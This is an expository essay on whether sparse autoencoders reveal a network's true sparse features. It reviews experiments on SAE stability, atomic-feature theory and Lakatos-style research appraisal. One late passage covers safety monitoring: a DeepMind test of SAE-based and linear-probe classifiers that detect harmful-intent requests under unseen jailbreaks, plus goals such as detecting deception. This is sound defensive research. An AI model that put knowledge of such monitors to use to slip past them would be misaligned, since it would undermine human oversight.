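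A task gives stronger evidence when a random dictionary fails at it. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a method for matching mathematical statements in one formal language, such as Lean 4, to their counterparts in another. The method compares the statements' SAE codes and gives more weight to latents that are rarely active. On Gemma-2-9B, it beat every baseline at every layer and dictionary size tested. With the same weighting, a random dictionary of equal width and sparsity did worse than the original activation vectors on every task.

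The comparison shows that the learned directions contribute to the success, because sparsity and width alone do not explain it. The success also depended on the weighting. Without it, the SAE codes did worse than the activation vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons, and their largest lead in the other three was 0.012. These results are good evidence for the claim about method on one kind of task. They support the claim about the network less directly, because directions can help to match statements even if the network doesn't compute with them.

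### Controlling false discoveries

Even a random dictionary will contain some latents that seem to track a chosen concept. If a researcher tests 32,000 latents for a correlation with sentiment, and each irrelevant latent has a 5% chance of passing, about 1,600 could pass by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem.

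1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy of its values, called a knockoff, without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs have to preserve the correlations among the latents.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the latents and knockoffs together.
3. Give each latent a score W, the absolute size of its weight in the classifier minus that of its knockoff.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate of false discoveries. Select the latents with W ≥ t.

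An irrelevant latent has no advantage over its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to luck.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with a target rate of 10%. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

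The 10% target applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. The guarantee requires the knockoffs to follow the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The true error rate may therefore differ from the target.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion is too strong, because a latent that perfectly tracks whether a text is in French should fail a test for sentiment in English film reviews, even if it matches a feature that the network uses. A latent from a partly random SAE could also pass if it happened to respond to positive words. Researchers can use knockoffs to find which latents are relevant to a label,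 which is valuable when there are thousands of candidates, but the method does not test whether the network's features are sparse.

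## How can the assumption be tested?

To test the sparsity assumption, researchers need a consequence of it that an SAE's design does not guarantee. A TopK SAE with K = 32 has an L0 of 32 on any data, so its L0 cannot test the assumption. But the design does not force two SAEs of different sizes to learn the same directions. If thousands of latents in one SAE have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with latents in another, far above the typical value of about 0.02 for random directions, sparse features in the network could explain the agreement.

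Researchers also have to rule out less interesting explanations for why SAEs match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that, according to DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. These SAEs may therefore match partly because of their starting weights.

### The atomic theory

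In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also proved the limits on linear reading, derive predictions from a postulate with two parts:

- Every vector the model produces is an exact sum of at most K out of M feature directions, with strengths that are never negative.
- The dictionary is well-behaved, meaning that no combination of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. In symbols, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where A is the dictionary and γ is a fixed positive number.

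The condition on the dictionary is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, and networks do not have to satisfy it. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored some features in opposite directions, which cancel when both features are active in equal amounts. A language model that did this would violate the postulate even if its features were very sparse.

Suppose the postulate is true, and every set of K features occurs on some inputs with freely varying strengths. The classical uniqueness theorems then rule out any other dictionary with the same total number of directions, M, and the same number per input, K. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extend this to dictionaries of other sizes. No well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and one with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K on some inputs. If K is 32, a dictionary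 with even one direction fewer than M would need at least 64 directions for some inputs.

They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own would then take two words instead of one, because the word for the pair would have to be combined with another meaning "no sidewalk".

The proof links each original direction to the directions that rebuild it in the new dictionary. Any group of up to 2K original directions is linearly independent, so rebuilding the group takes at least as many new directions as it has members. If the new dictionary never uses more than 2K − 1 directions on an input, any K original directions can also be rebuilt from at most 2K − 1 new ones in total. Together, these two facts imply that each original direction can be paired with its own new direction, so the new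 dictionary cannot be smaller than the original.

### From the theory to predictions

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, and their reconstructions are never exact. The main result, which the researchers call the recovery principle, covers this case. It concerns an SAE with m latents and the correct K, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. The SAE then has a latent that closely matches feature i whenever

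pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to more features, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that exactly K features are present on every input, that no feature is present only when some other one is, and that strengths are well spread out.

The theorem's guarantee can be weak. If the share of inputs containing a feature falls with the feature's rank i as 1/i², the guarantee covers about √m features for an SAE with m latents, ignoring constants. With 4,096 latents, that is 64 features. If the share is instead 1/i and there are a million features, the shares of those beyond the 131,072 most common add up to about 2, so no feature qualifies unless C is below one half. The theorem gives a reason to expect some agreement between SAEs, but it doesn't predict a percentage that an experiment could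 contradict.

A version for hierarchies covers parent features such as "animal" and child features such as "dog". It guarantees that latents are active on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions. This is consistent with the example of absorption, in which the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, because the two features in that example always had the same strength, so one latent could reproduce both. One latent can't do this if the strengths vary independently, and a TopK SAE has no L1 penalty that would favor using one anyway.

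Peng, Kleinberg and Garg draw three predictions from these results:

- Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share latents for the features that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs have latents for parent and child features at the same time, even if the parent's latent disappeared at a medium size.

These predictions were worth testing because earlier work had reported that latents split in larger SAEs and differ between training runs.

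### Results on two embedding models

The researchers tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 entries, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts, and raised K from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one match.

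In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had matches in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by where they pointed, lowered the figures to 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that were active on more texts were usually more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

Synthetic data indicate roughly how much agreement to expect when the postulate holds. The researchers built vectors in 512 dimensions from 4,096 features, with exactly eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct K. In one representative setting, about 94 to 96% of latents persisted by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share is much lower in the embedding models. The gap might come from a poor choice of K or the greater number of features in text, but we would also expect it if the postulate were only roughly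 true.

For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on the pair of mixtures, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. One mixture contained all the others, so some pairs shared texts. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because two components that account for similar amounts of variation can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. The comparison shows that similar data do not produce matching directions under every method, but it does not show that only sparse features could match.

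The third test used known categories: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, the researchers chose the latent and threshold that detected it best on half of the data, then measured accuracy on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average accuracy was highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent unless the text explicitly asked which continent the city was in.

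As the SAEs grew, a single latent for the letter "a" disappeared and then returned, as predicted. In the smallest SAE, one latent responded to 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24% and 34% of these words, respectively, and other latents responded to the rest. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again responded to 95% and 93%.

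However, the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same K as the largest. The parent latent had apparently been missing because K was too small, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes latents mix features. Increasing size alone therefore did not bring the latent back. With K fixed at 128, 58.7% of directions from the 4,096-latent SAEs still persisted for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron, so the first prediction does not depend on raising K with size.

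### Do stable latents come from the text or the network?

A latent could recur in every SAE because the texts fall into natural groups, whether or not the network computes with those groups. The animal-drawing network has no giraffe variable, but it would probably pass all three tests, because SAEs of many sizes, trained on different sets of requests, would all have a "giraffe" latent.

The comparison between the two embedding models leaves the same doubt. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in one model's largest SAE had a partner in the other's that was active on much the same texts. This could be because the models compute similar features, or because they preserve the same groups of texts.

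A random network helps separate these explanations, since it receives the same text but has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) used this comparison to study agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds. SAEs trained on GPT-2 had a large group of latents that recurred in nearly every run. That group almost vanished when SAEs were trained in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, although language models could still write accurate descriptions of many latents. Agreement between seeds therefore detects something that interpretability scores miss.

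This is good evidence that the text alone does not produce the stable latents. However, both sets of SAEs had K = 64, which may be far too high for a network that only mixes word vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher K makes latents less stable. Even if stability does come from training, a trained network could have learned to put giraffes close together without using a giraffe variable. Showing that it uses one would require changing the latent and measuring the effect on later layers.

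The tests on embedding models also provide little evidence about the inside of a language model. An embedding represents a whole text so that it can be compared with others, whereas an activation vector in the middle of a model also holds the information later layers use to predict a word. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing such vectors next.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 42% of latents were shared for SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

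Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE still had no match in any of the others. Some of these "orphans" had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A researcher who trained a single SAE would therefore miss many readable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

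The embedding study included a similar check, shown here for the Gemini model.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 latents, agreement between seeds is not much higher than on Pythia, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Larger SAEs have more matching latents, although these make up a smaller share of the total. This is consistent with the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery of only the common features, so seeds can differ on the rare ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to be shared and the least active ones were not, although many orphans were active more often than latents found in every run.

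The row for 512 latents shows that a latent can be reproducible without being one of the network's basic features. Nearly all of these latents recur with another seed, but about 40% lack a match in at least one larger SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call such latents "molecules" because they combine several features. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

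Disagreement between seeds doesn't count against sparse features, because SAEs don't reliably agree even when such features exist. The synthetic experiments by Nelson and colleagues are one example. In another, Wang and colleagues tested SAEs on data with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active at a time, where the true dictionary is almost certainly unique. The directions in an ordinary SAE had an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true ones. An SAE that also had to put its latents in order reached 0.81, though the data suited it because some features were much more common than others. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE agreed better between seeds than the other SAEs for roughly the first thousand latents but worse overall.

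Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 to study what changes between runs. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

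The unstable directions changed from run to run but stayed in much the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, the researchers generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Each direction for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, but the plane itself was much more reproducible.

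Every vector in that experiment is a sum of eight features out of 100, so sparsity and linearity both hold. The postulate is still false because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which means the dictionary is not well-behaved. If GPT-2 stores some features this way, its vectors could be sparse sums with no unique decomposition.

The evidence that GPT-2 does so is limited. Its unstable directions effectively occupy around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. This restricts them much less than a plane would, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this restriction explains every unstable latent.

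Stability alone is also a poor way to choose an SAE. In the same study, an SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62 had almost no unstable latents, while a TopK SAE with K = 64 had 10%. But the L1 SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. A method can also produce the same error in every run. Absorption, for instance, lowers the L1 loss, so good training should produce it repeatedly.

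### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. A position on a circle takes two numbers to describe, and neither means much without the other.

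This counts against the form of the linear representation hypothesis in which each feature has one direction and one strength, but not against sparsity, because most text doesn't mention weekdays. A network could have thousands of features with two or three dimensions each and use only a few at a time. Engels and colleagues proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis for such features. An ordinary SAE would split each one across several latents, as in the earlier example of weekdays around a circle.

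Such features could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an argument by Bhalla and others that a feature with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of SAE directions, so separate runs need not produce the same set.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reply that circles do not contradict their theory. They took twelve latents related to months from their largest Gemini SAE and recorded how active each was on the 366 dates of a leap year. They recovered a curved arrangement of the dates from the main patterns in these activations, without using the latents' directions. Ordinary sparse features can produce a curve if the latents for neighbouring months are active together on some dates. They chose the latents by inspection, so the result shows that a sparse code can contain a circle, but not that the network's circles arise this way.

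The reply works only if the latents' directions are sufficiently independent. If K is at least two, the postulate does not allow the seven weekday directions to lie in one plane. Researchers could check how many dimensions the seven directions span. If each direction has a substantial component of its own outside the plane, the circle is only a two-dimensional projection of a dictionary that is consistent with the postulate.

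Engels and colleagues also reported that the models' circles represent time as continuous, with early hours shifting a weekday towards the previous day and late hours shifting it towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average vectors for the seven days, moved a weekday's vector around it in equal increments at an early layer, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each weekday and large between weekdays, so the model responded in something like seven steps.

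The points between days on the ring did not seem to represent anything. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the vector along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event, while pushing it in a direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, weekday vectors also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty.

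A sparse dictionary suits seven separate states better than a continuous ring, since seven latents can cover every point that occurs. But the latents would still leave out the order of the days, which lies in the angles between their directions, and the models use that order for arithmetic. The result may not extend to colours or numbers, which vary more continuously than weekdays. It also depends on the layer, because the response was smoother when Gupta and colleagues moved the vector in a layer close to the output.

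### Latents that are active most of the time

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs, which seems to contradict the sparsity assumption. Researchers sometimes treat these latents as training failures, but a network might well have dense features, such as a token's position in the text or how formal the writing is.

A few dense features are compatible with the postulate, which limits how many features are present on one input, not how often each one is present. If K is 64, ten features could be present on every input and leave room for 54 others. But the theorems do not cover such features, because the uniqueness theorem assumes that each feature is absent on some inputs, and the recovery principle assumes that each is absent on some of the inputs where another is present. An SAE could therefore represent a dense feature badly even if the rest of the theory were right.

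Researchers can test whether a dense latent is meaningful as they would any other latent, by checking whether it recurs across seeds and sizes and whether changing it alters the network's output in a way that fits its description. If many dense latents passed, each input would need a much larger K. Sparsity itself would be in doubt only if K then had to approach half the number of dimensions, which is the spark condition's limit.

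### Results that would count against the postulate

If vectors are exact sums of at most K features, as the postulate holds, a large enough, well-trained SAE should reconstruct them almost perfectly once K is high enough. If the error stayed substantial until K reached thousands, even as researchers enlarged SAEs and improved their encoders, that would be strong evidence against sparse features. A large error at K = 32 would show only that 32 is too few.

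Under the recovery principle, rare latents can appear and disappear as size increases, but latents for the most common features should persist through every increase. If latents for these common features kept disappearing at suitable values of K, either the postulate would be false or the features would occur together too regularly for the theorem to apply.

Researchers could also run a control by training SAEs of several sizes on random vectors that have the same average and the same correlations between entries as the real embeddings, but no sparse structure. If 70% of latents persisted there too, the agreement on real embeddings would no longer support the postulate, though it would not refute it.

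All of these tests depend on K. When latents fail to match, a defender of the theory can say that K was wrong, and for the letter "a" that seems to have been correct. To keep defenders from excusing every failure this way, researchers would have to choose K by a rule that does not depend on the matches. For example, they could pick the value at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose, and only then compare SAEs of different sizes.

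## What role does the assumption play in how research is done?

A researcher who blames the choice of K when latents fail to match keeps the sparsity assumption and changes a detail of the method. Scientists often do this, and sometimes they are right to. Whether it is reasonable for SAEs depends on how the researcher treats the assumption and what the changes lead to.

### Hypothesis, definition, tool or commitment

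A researcher who treats sparsity as a hypothesis claims that only a few of a network's features are active on a typical input, and accepts that experiments could show otherwise. Before testing, the researcher needs only a reason to think the claim is worth testing, which the arguments from data and capacity provide. But to be precise enough for experiments to refute, the claim needs an upper limit on how many features are active at once and a definition of a feature that doesn't depend on what SAEs find.

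Sparsity can also be part of the definition of "feature". Suppose a researcher counts a direction as a feature only if it belongs to a dictionary that needs at most 32 active directions per input. The researcher could then never find a network with dense features, because the definition excludes them. A definition needs no evidence, but the researcher still needs a reason to think that features in this sense matter to the network, and can't report their sparsity as a discovery.

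Loosening a definition after a failure also protects a claim from evidence. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in the discussion of his 2024 essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that defenders of the idea that features are directions often adopt a vaguer definition of "feature" when someone finds a mechanism that does not fit.

Even a fixed definition of "feature" can be ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for a part of the network that carries information, such as a direction, and for the property that part represents. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. A latent that is active only on formal French texts about music is one vehicle, but its content combines three properties. Someone who says that few features are active therefore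 has to specify whether they are counting vehicles or contents.

A researcher who treats sparsity as a tool claims only that sparse methods help with some task. Supporting this claim requires a fair comparison with other methods on that task, including the resources each one uses, but no evidence about the network's own features. The researcher therefore cannot draw certain conclusions about the network, for example that it lacks a feature because a useful list of latents omits it.

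Finally, a researcher can keep sparsity as a methodological commitment that guides what to try next. This resembles the bet on sparsity, but it lasts through years of research instead of a single analysis. The researcher has to show that research based on sparsity is making progress, but not that sparsity is probably true.

Problems arise when people switch between these positions. Someone might tell critics that sparsity is only a useful tool, then treat it as an established fact when checking a model for dangerous features.

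### A protected core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of when a commitment of this kind is reasonable. He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change.

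The core usually predicts little by itself. An astronomer can't predict where a planet will appear from Newton's laws without also making assumptions about the positions and masses of the bodies involved. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but the failed prediction doesn't show which. Newtonians kept the laws and looked for a mistake in the assumptions, such as the omission of an undiscovered planet.

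Any doctrine could survive this way, so Lakatos needed a test to separate good programmes from bad ones. He called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict facts that no one would expect from its earlier versions or from rival programmes, and some of those predictions succeed. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who observed a short stretch of a comet's path and calculated when and where it would return decades later. In a degenerating programme, people change their theories only to accommodate facts they already know.

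For SAE research, the core is the claim that activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions. The protective belt includes the dictionary size, K, the form of the penalty, the encoder design and the choice of training data. Here too, the core predicts hardly anything until researchers fill in the details. For example, it cannot be used on its own to predict what reconstruction error an SAE with 16,384 latents should reach.

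### Repairs and new predictions

SAE research began with a successful prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted. As Smith describes it, the work on toy models of superposition gave theoretical reasons to expect features along overlapping directions. This implied that something like an SAE should find interpretable features, and SAEs did. Researchers knew that single neurons were hard to interpret, so the result was not obvious beforehand. It looks less impressive now that Heap and colleagues have found readable latents in transformers with random weights. We would also expect readable latents under a rival explanation, that the sparsity comes from the text.

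Many of the later changes were repairs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addressed problems that the L1 penalty causes, such as its tendency to shrink latents. Its encoder determines whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, so the penalty can limit how many latents are active without distorting their strength. This improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. But the penalty shrinks latents on any data, so correcting the problem gives no evidence about whether a network's features are sparse. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on tasks people care about.

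Matryoshka SAEs are a more substantial repair because they reduce absorption, a problem that makes latents unreliable as detectors. But researchers already knew about absorption, so reducing it doesn't confirm a new prediction.

When a latent splits in a larger SAE, researchers have sometimes taken this to mean that the network had several finer features all along. Smith notes that a team at Anthropic, after training an SAE with 34 million latents, speculated that there could be orders of magnitude more features. He gives a simple case in which this reasoning goes wrong. A network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, but a large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the network would need 200 features and the SAE could learn 10,000 latents. A researcher who counts every split as a discovery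 will find support for the theory at every dictionary size, which is what Lakatos meant by accommodating known facts.

A repair can also lead to a new prediction, as when astronomers explain an irregular orbit by proposing an unseen planet and then find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method of choosing L0 is a modest example. The method uses only the overlap between dictionary directions, but SAEs with an L0 near the chosen value also did best at sparse probing.

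The atomic theory's prediction that latents persist in larger SAEs was also new, and it mostly succeeded. By Lakatos's standard, though, a prediction counts fully only if no rival theory predicts the same result. Natural groups in the texts could also make latents persist.

At least one clear prediction failed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expected classifiers based on a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar data better than linear probes, which use the whole activation vector. They trained both to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks (instructions meant to bypass a model's safeguards). The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. Classifiers with at least five latents came close to that score on familiar data but did worse on the new data.

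The team then adjusted the protective belt. They thought the SAEs might lack features specific to conversations, so they trained the SAEs further on chat data. This improved the classifiers, but not enough to match the linear probe. They also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should win such a comparison. Both responses are sensible, but neither led to a new prediction that succeeded.

The programme started well, then produced many repairs and only a few new predictions, some of which failed or did not rule out a rival explanation. Lakatos's account doesn't require researchers to stop at this point. He thought a young programme might need decades before its predictions began to succeed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in his view even a degenerating one can recover.

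### Simplicity in linguistics and biology

Generative linguistics, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded, has relied on simplicity for much longer than interpretability research. In the 1950s, generative linguists used simplicity to choose between theories, preferring grammars with fewer and shorter rules. In the 1960s, Chomsky proposed that a child's mind also uses a measure of simplicity to select one grammar from the many that fit what the child has heard. In the 1990s, his Minimalist Program made simplicity a research goal. It started from the conjecture that the human capacity for language is an optimal way of linking sound and meaning, with as little machinery of its own as possible.

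Philosophers have objected that linguists gave little justification for either use of simplicity and often failed to distinguish the two. A short grammar describes a language simply, but a speaker's mind may still work in a complicated way. SAE researchers make the same mistake if they treat a sparse code as proof of a sparse network.

These philosophers also suggested how linguists could do better. Experiments in cognitive science indicate that people favour patterns with short descriptions in many kinds of task, not only in language, which gives linguists some independent evidence that simplicity plays a role in the mind. Linguists can separately defend simple theories by arguing that they help us understand things. For SAEs, the corresponding evidence about the network would have to come from experiments that show, without using a sparse method, that training leads networks to use few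 variables at a time. The argument about understanding supports only the claim about the reader.

Some biologists doubt that simplicity is a good guide in their field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, as warning that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". He seems to have thought that living things are too obviously complex for anyone to assume they are simple.

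A trained network is more like an organism than a planet's orbit in that nobody designed its parts, and training keeps whatever reduces the loss, whether or not people can understand it. This suggests that the success of simple laws in physics is a poor reason to expect simple parts in a network. The comparison has limits, because researchers can measure every activation in a network and retrain it from scratch, which biologists can't do with a species.

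Defenders of simplicity answer that even in a complex world, we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that account for it equally well. This helps us choose between dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. But it only partly justifies an SAE's sparsity penalty, which can also favor a sparser code when its reconstruction error is larger.

### Disagreements about sparse autoencoders

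In his essay on what SAEs can be expected to find, Smith accepts a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions. He doubts the strong form, that they represent everything this way, and questions whether each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If the strong form were true and each direction had such a meaning, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, and someone could make a model safe by checking the list for dangerous features. Researchers have proposed this strategy, which they call enumerative safety.

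Smith gives examples of what the list could miss. Many computer programs use a counter to count how often they have repeated a step. A network might have a similar variable, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output and makes sense only as part of the procedure. Other knowledge may not be stored in any variable. The chess program AlphaZero can choose a strong move by searching through hundreds of continuations, and no single part of it has to contain the reason for its choice. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit.

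These objections concern linearity and meaning, so even if Smith is right, a network's features could still be sparse. But a sparse dictionary would then leave out part of what the network does. Smith was working on SAEs when he wrote the essay and thought they could be useful without the strong claims. In a later review of the essay, he said he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He added that SAEs remain valuable for exploration.

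In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to other work, including comparisons between different versions of a model. They had reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception. The experiment on harmful intent was one attempt to find such a use. Its failure alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also reported negative results, the known faults of SAEs were accumulating, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. The team said they might return to SAEs if researchers made real progress on the main faults, and they recommended studying those faults instead of making further small improvements in reconstruction error.

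The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better. He thought the result was instead evidence against the idea that classifiers are more reliable when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A member of the team replied that SAEs should still help with tasks people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had missed the relevant concept. Marks seems right about what the experiment can show, especially since the team had come to doubt its own prediction. His objection is weaker against the decision, which was also based on the other failures.

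Peng and colleagues think that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In concept detection and steering, researchers already know which concept they want, and there are good direct methods for finding or using it. SAEs are more promising for discovering unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. Linear probes don't work for this because training one requires examples labelled with the concept, which the researcher hasn't thought of yet.

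An example from the DeepMind experiment fits this view. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. This led the team to notice that only the harmless requests included questions, and they corrected the dataset. They acknowledge that a simpler method might also have found the flaw.

Peng and colleagues' distinction is plausible, but they drew it partly to explain existing results. It would be better supported if SAEs went on to beat strong alternatives at new discovery tasks. Testing this on headlines would require no assumption about the network's features, since the researcher can check each suggestion against the number of clicks. But a researcher using SAEs to discover how a language model does addition has to show that the model uses the concepts on the list.

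Williams and colleagues question an assumption shared by many people on both sides, that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without deciding which level is the true one. Splitting looks like a failure if there is only one correct dictionary, but a coarse and a fine dictionary might be useful for different purposes. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

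This would remove some of the apparent problems with SAEs, but it would also weaken the claims researchers could make for sparsity. If several decompositions are acceptable, some of them may be dense, and sparsity becomes a reason to choose one for a particular purpose. Some decompositions would still be unacceptable, because the absorbed "animal" latent that does not fire on dogs would be a bad detector of animals at any level of description.

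### What would make the commitment reasonable

Researchers can reasonably assume sparsity before they have established it, if they state the assumption openly. Smith argues that many rely on the strong feature hypothesis in their methods without defending it. For example, ranking latents by how well people can describe the inputs that activate them only makes sense if each latent should have a meaning on its own. A paper that uses an SAE could state which form of the assumption its conclusions depend on, and whether they would still hold if the network's features were dense.

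Alternatives also need funding. A reader of Smith's essay complained that too much of the field depended on the same approach, and suggested more varied teams at large laboratories and more money for people outside the main agenda. Lakatos's test gives another reason to fund alternatives. We can tell whether a prediction is new only by comparing it with what rivals predict, so a programme without developed rivals is hard to judge. Parameter decomposition competes with SAEs, but it also looks for explanations that use few components on each input, so it isn't a rival to the sparsity assumption itself. To test that assumption, some researchers would have to develop methods that don't depend on it.

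The most contentious requirement is to decide in advance what would justify stopping. Karl Popper demanded that scientists name the observations that would make them give up a theory. Lakatos replied that Newton's followers could not have done so, since they could always blame another assumption. His objection is a good one against declaring a theory false after one failure, but researchers can set conditions for moving their time and money elsewhere without claiming to have refuted it. A laboratory might choose five tasks on which SAEs ought to help, and agree to reassign half of its SAE researchers if simple methods outperform them on four.

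The dispute over harmful intent shows that such a condition must be chosen carefully. If even a perfect SAE would lose on a task, a loss there is not evidence about sparsity. Researchers could first use synthetic data, where they know the true features and can build the correct dictionary, to rule out tasks on which that dictionary has no advantage.

Some researchers may want to continue even after the conditions for stopping have been met. Lakatos didn't think it was dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its supporters kept the record of its failures public.
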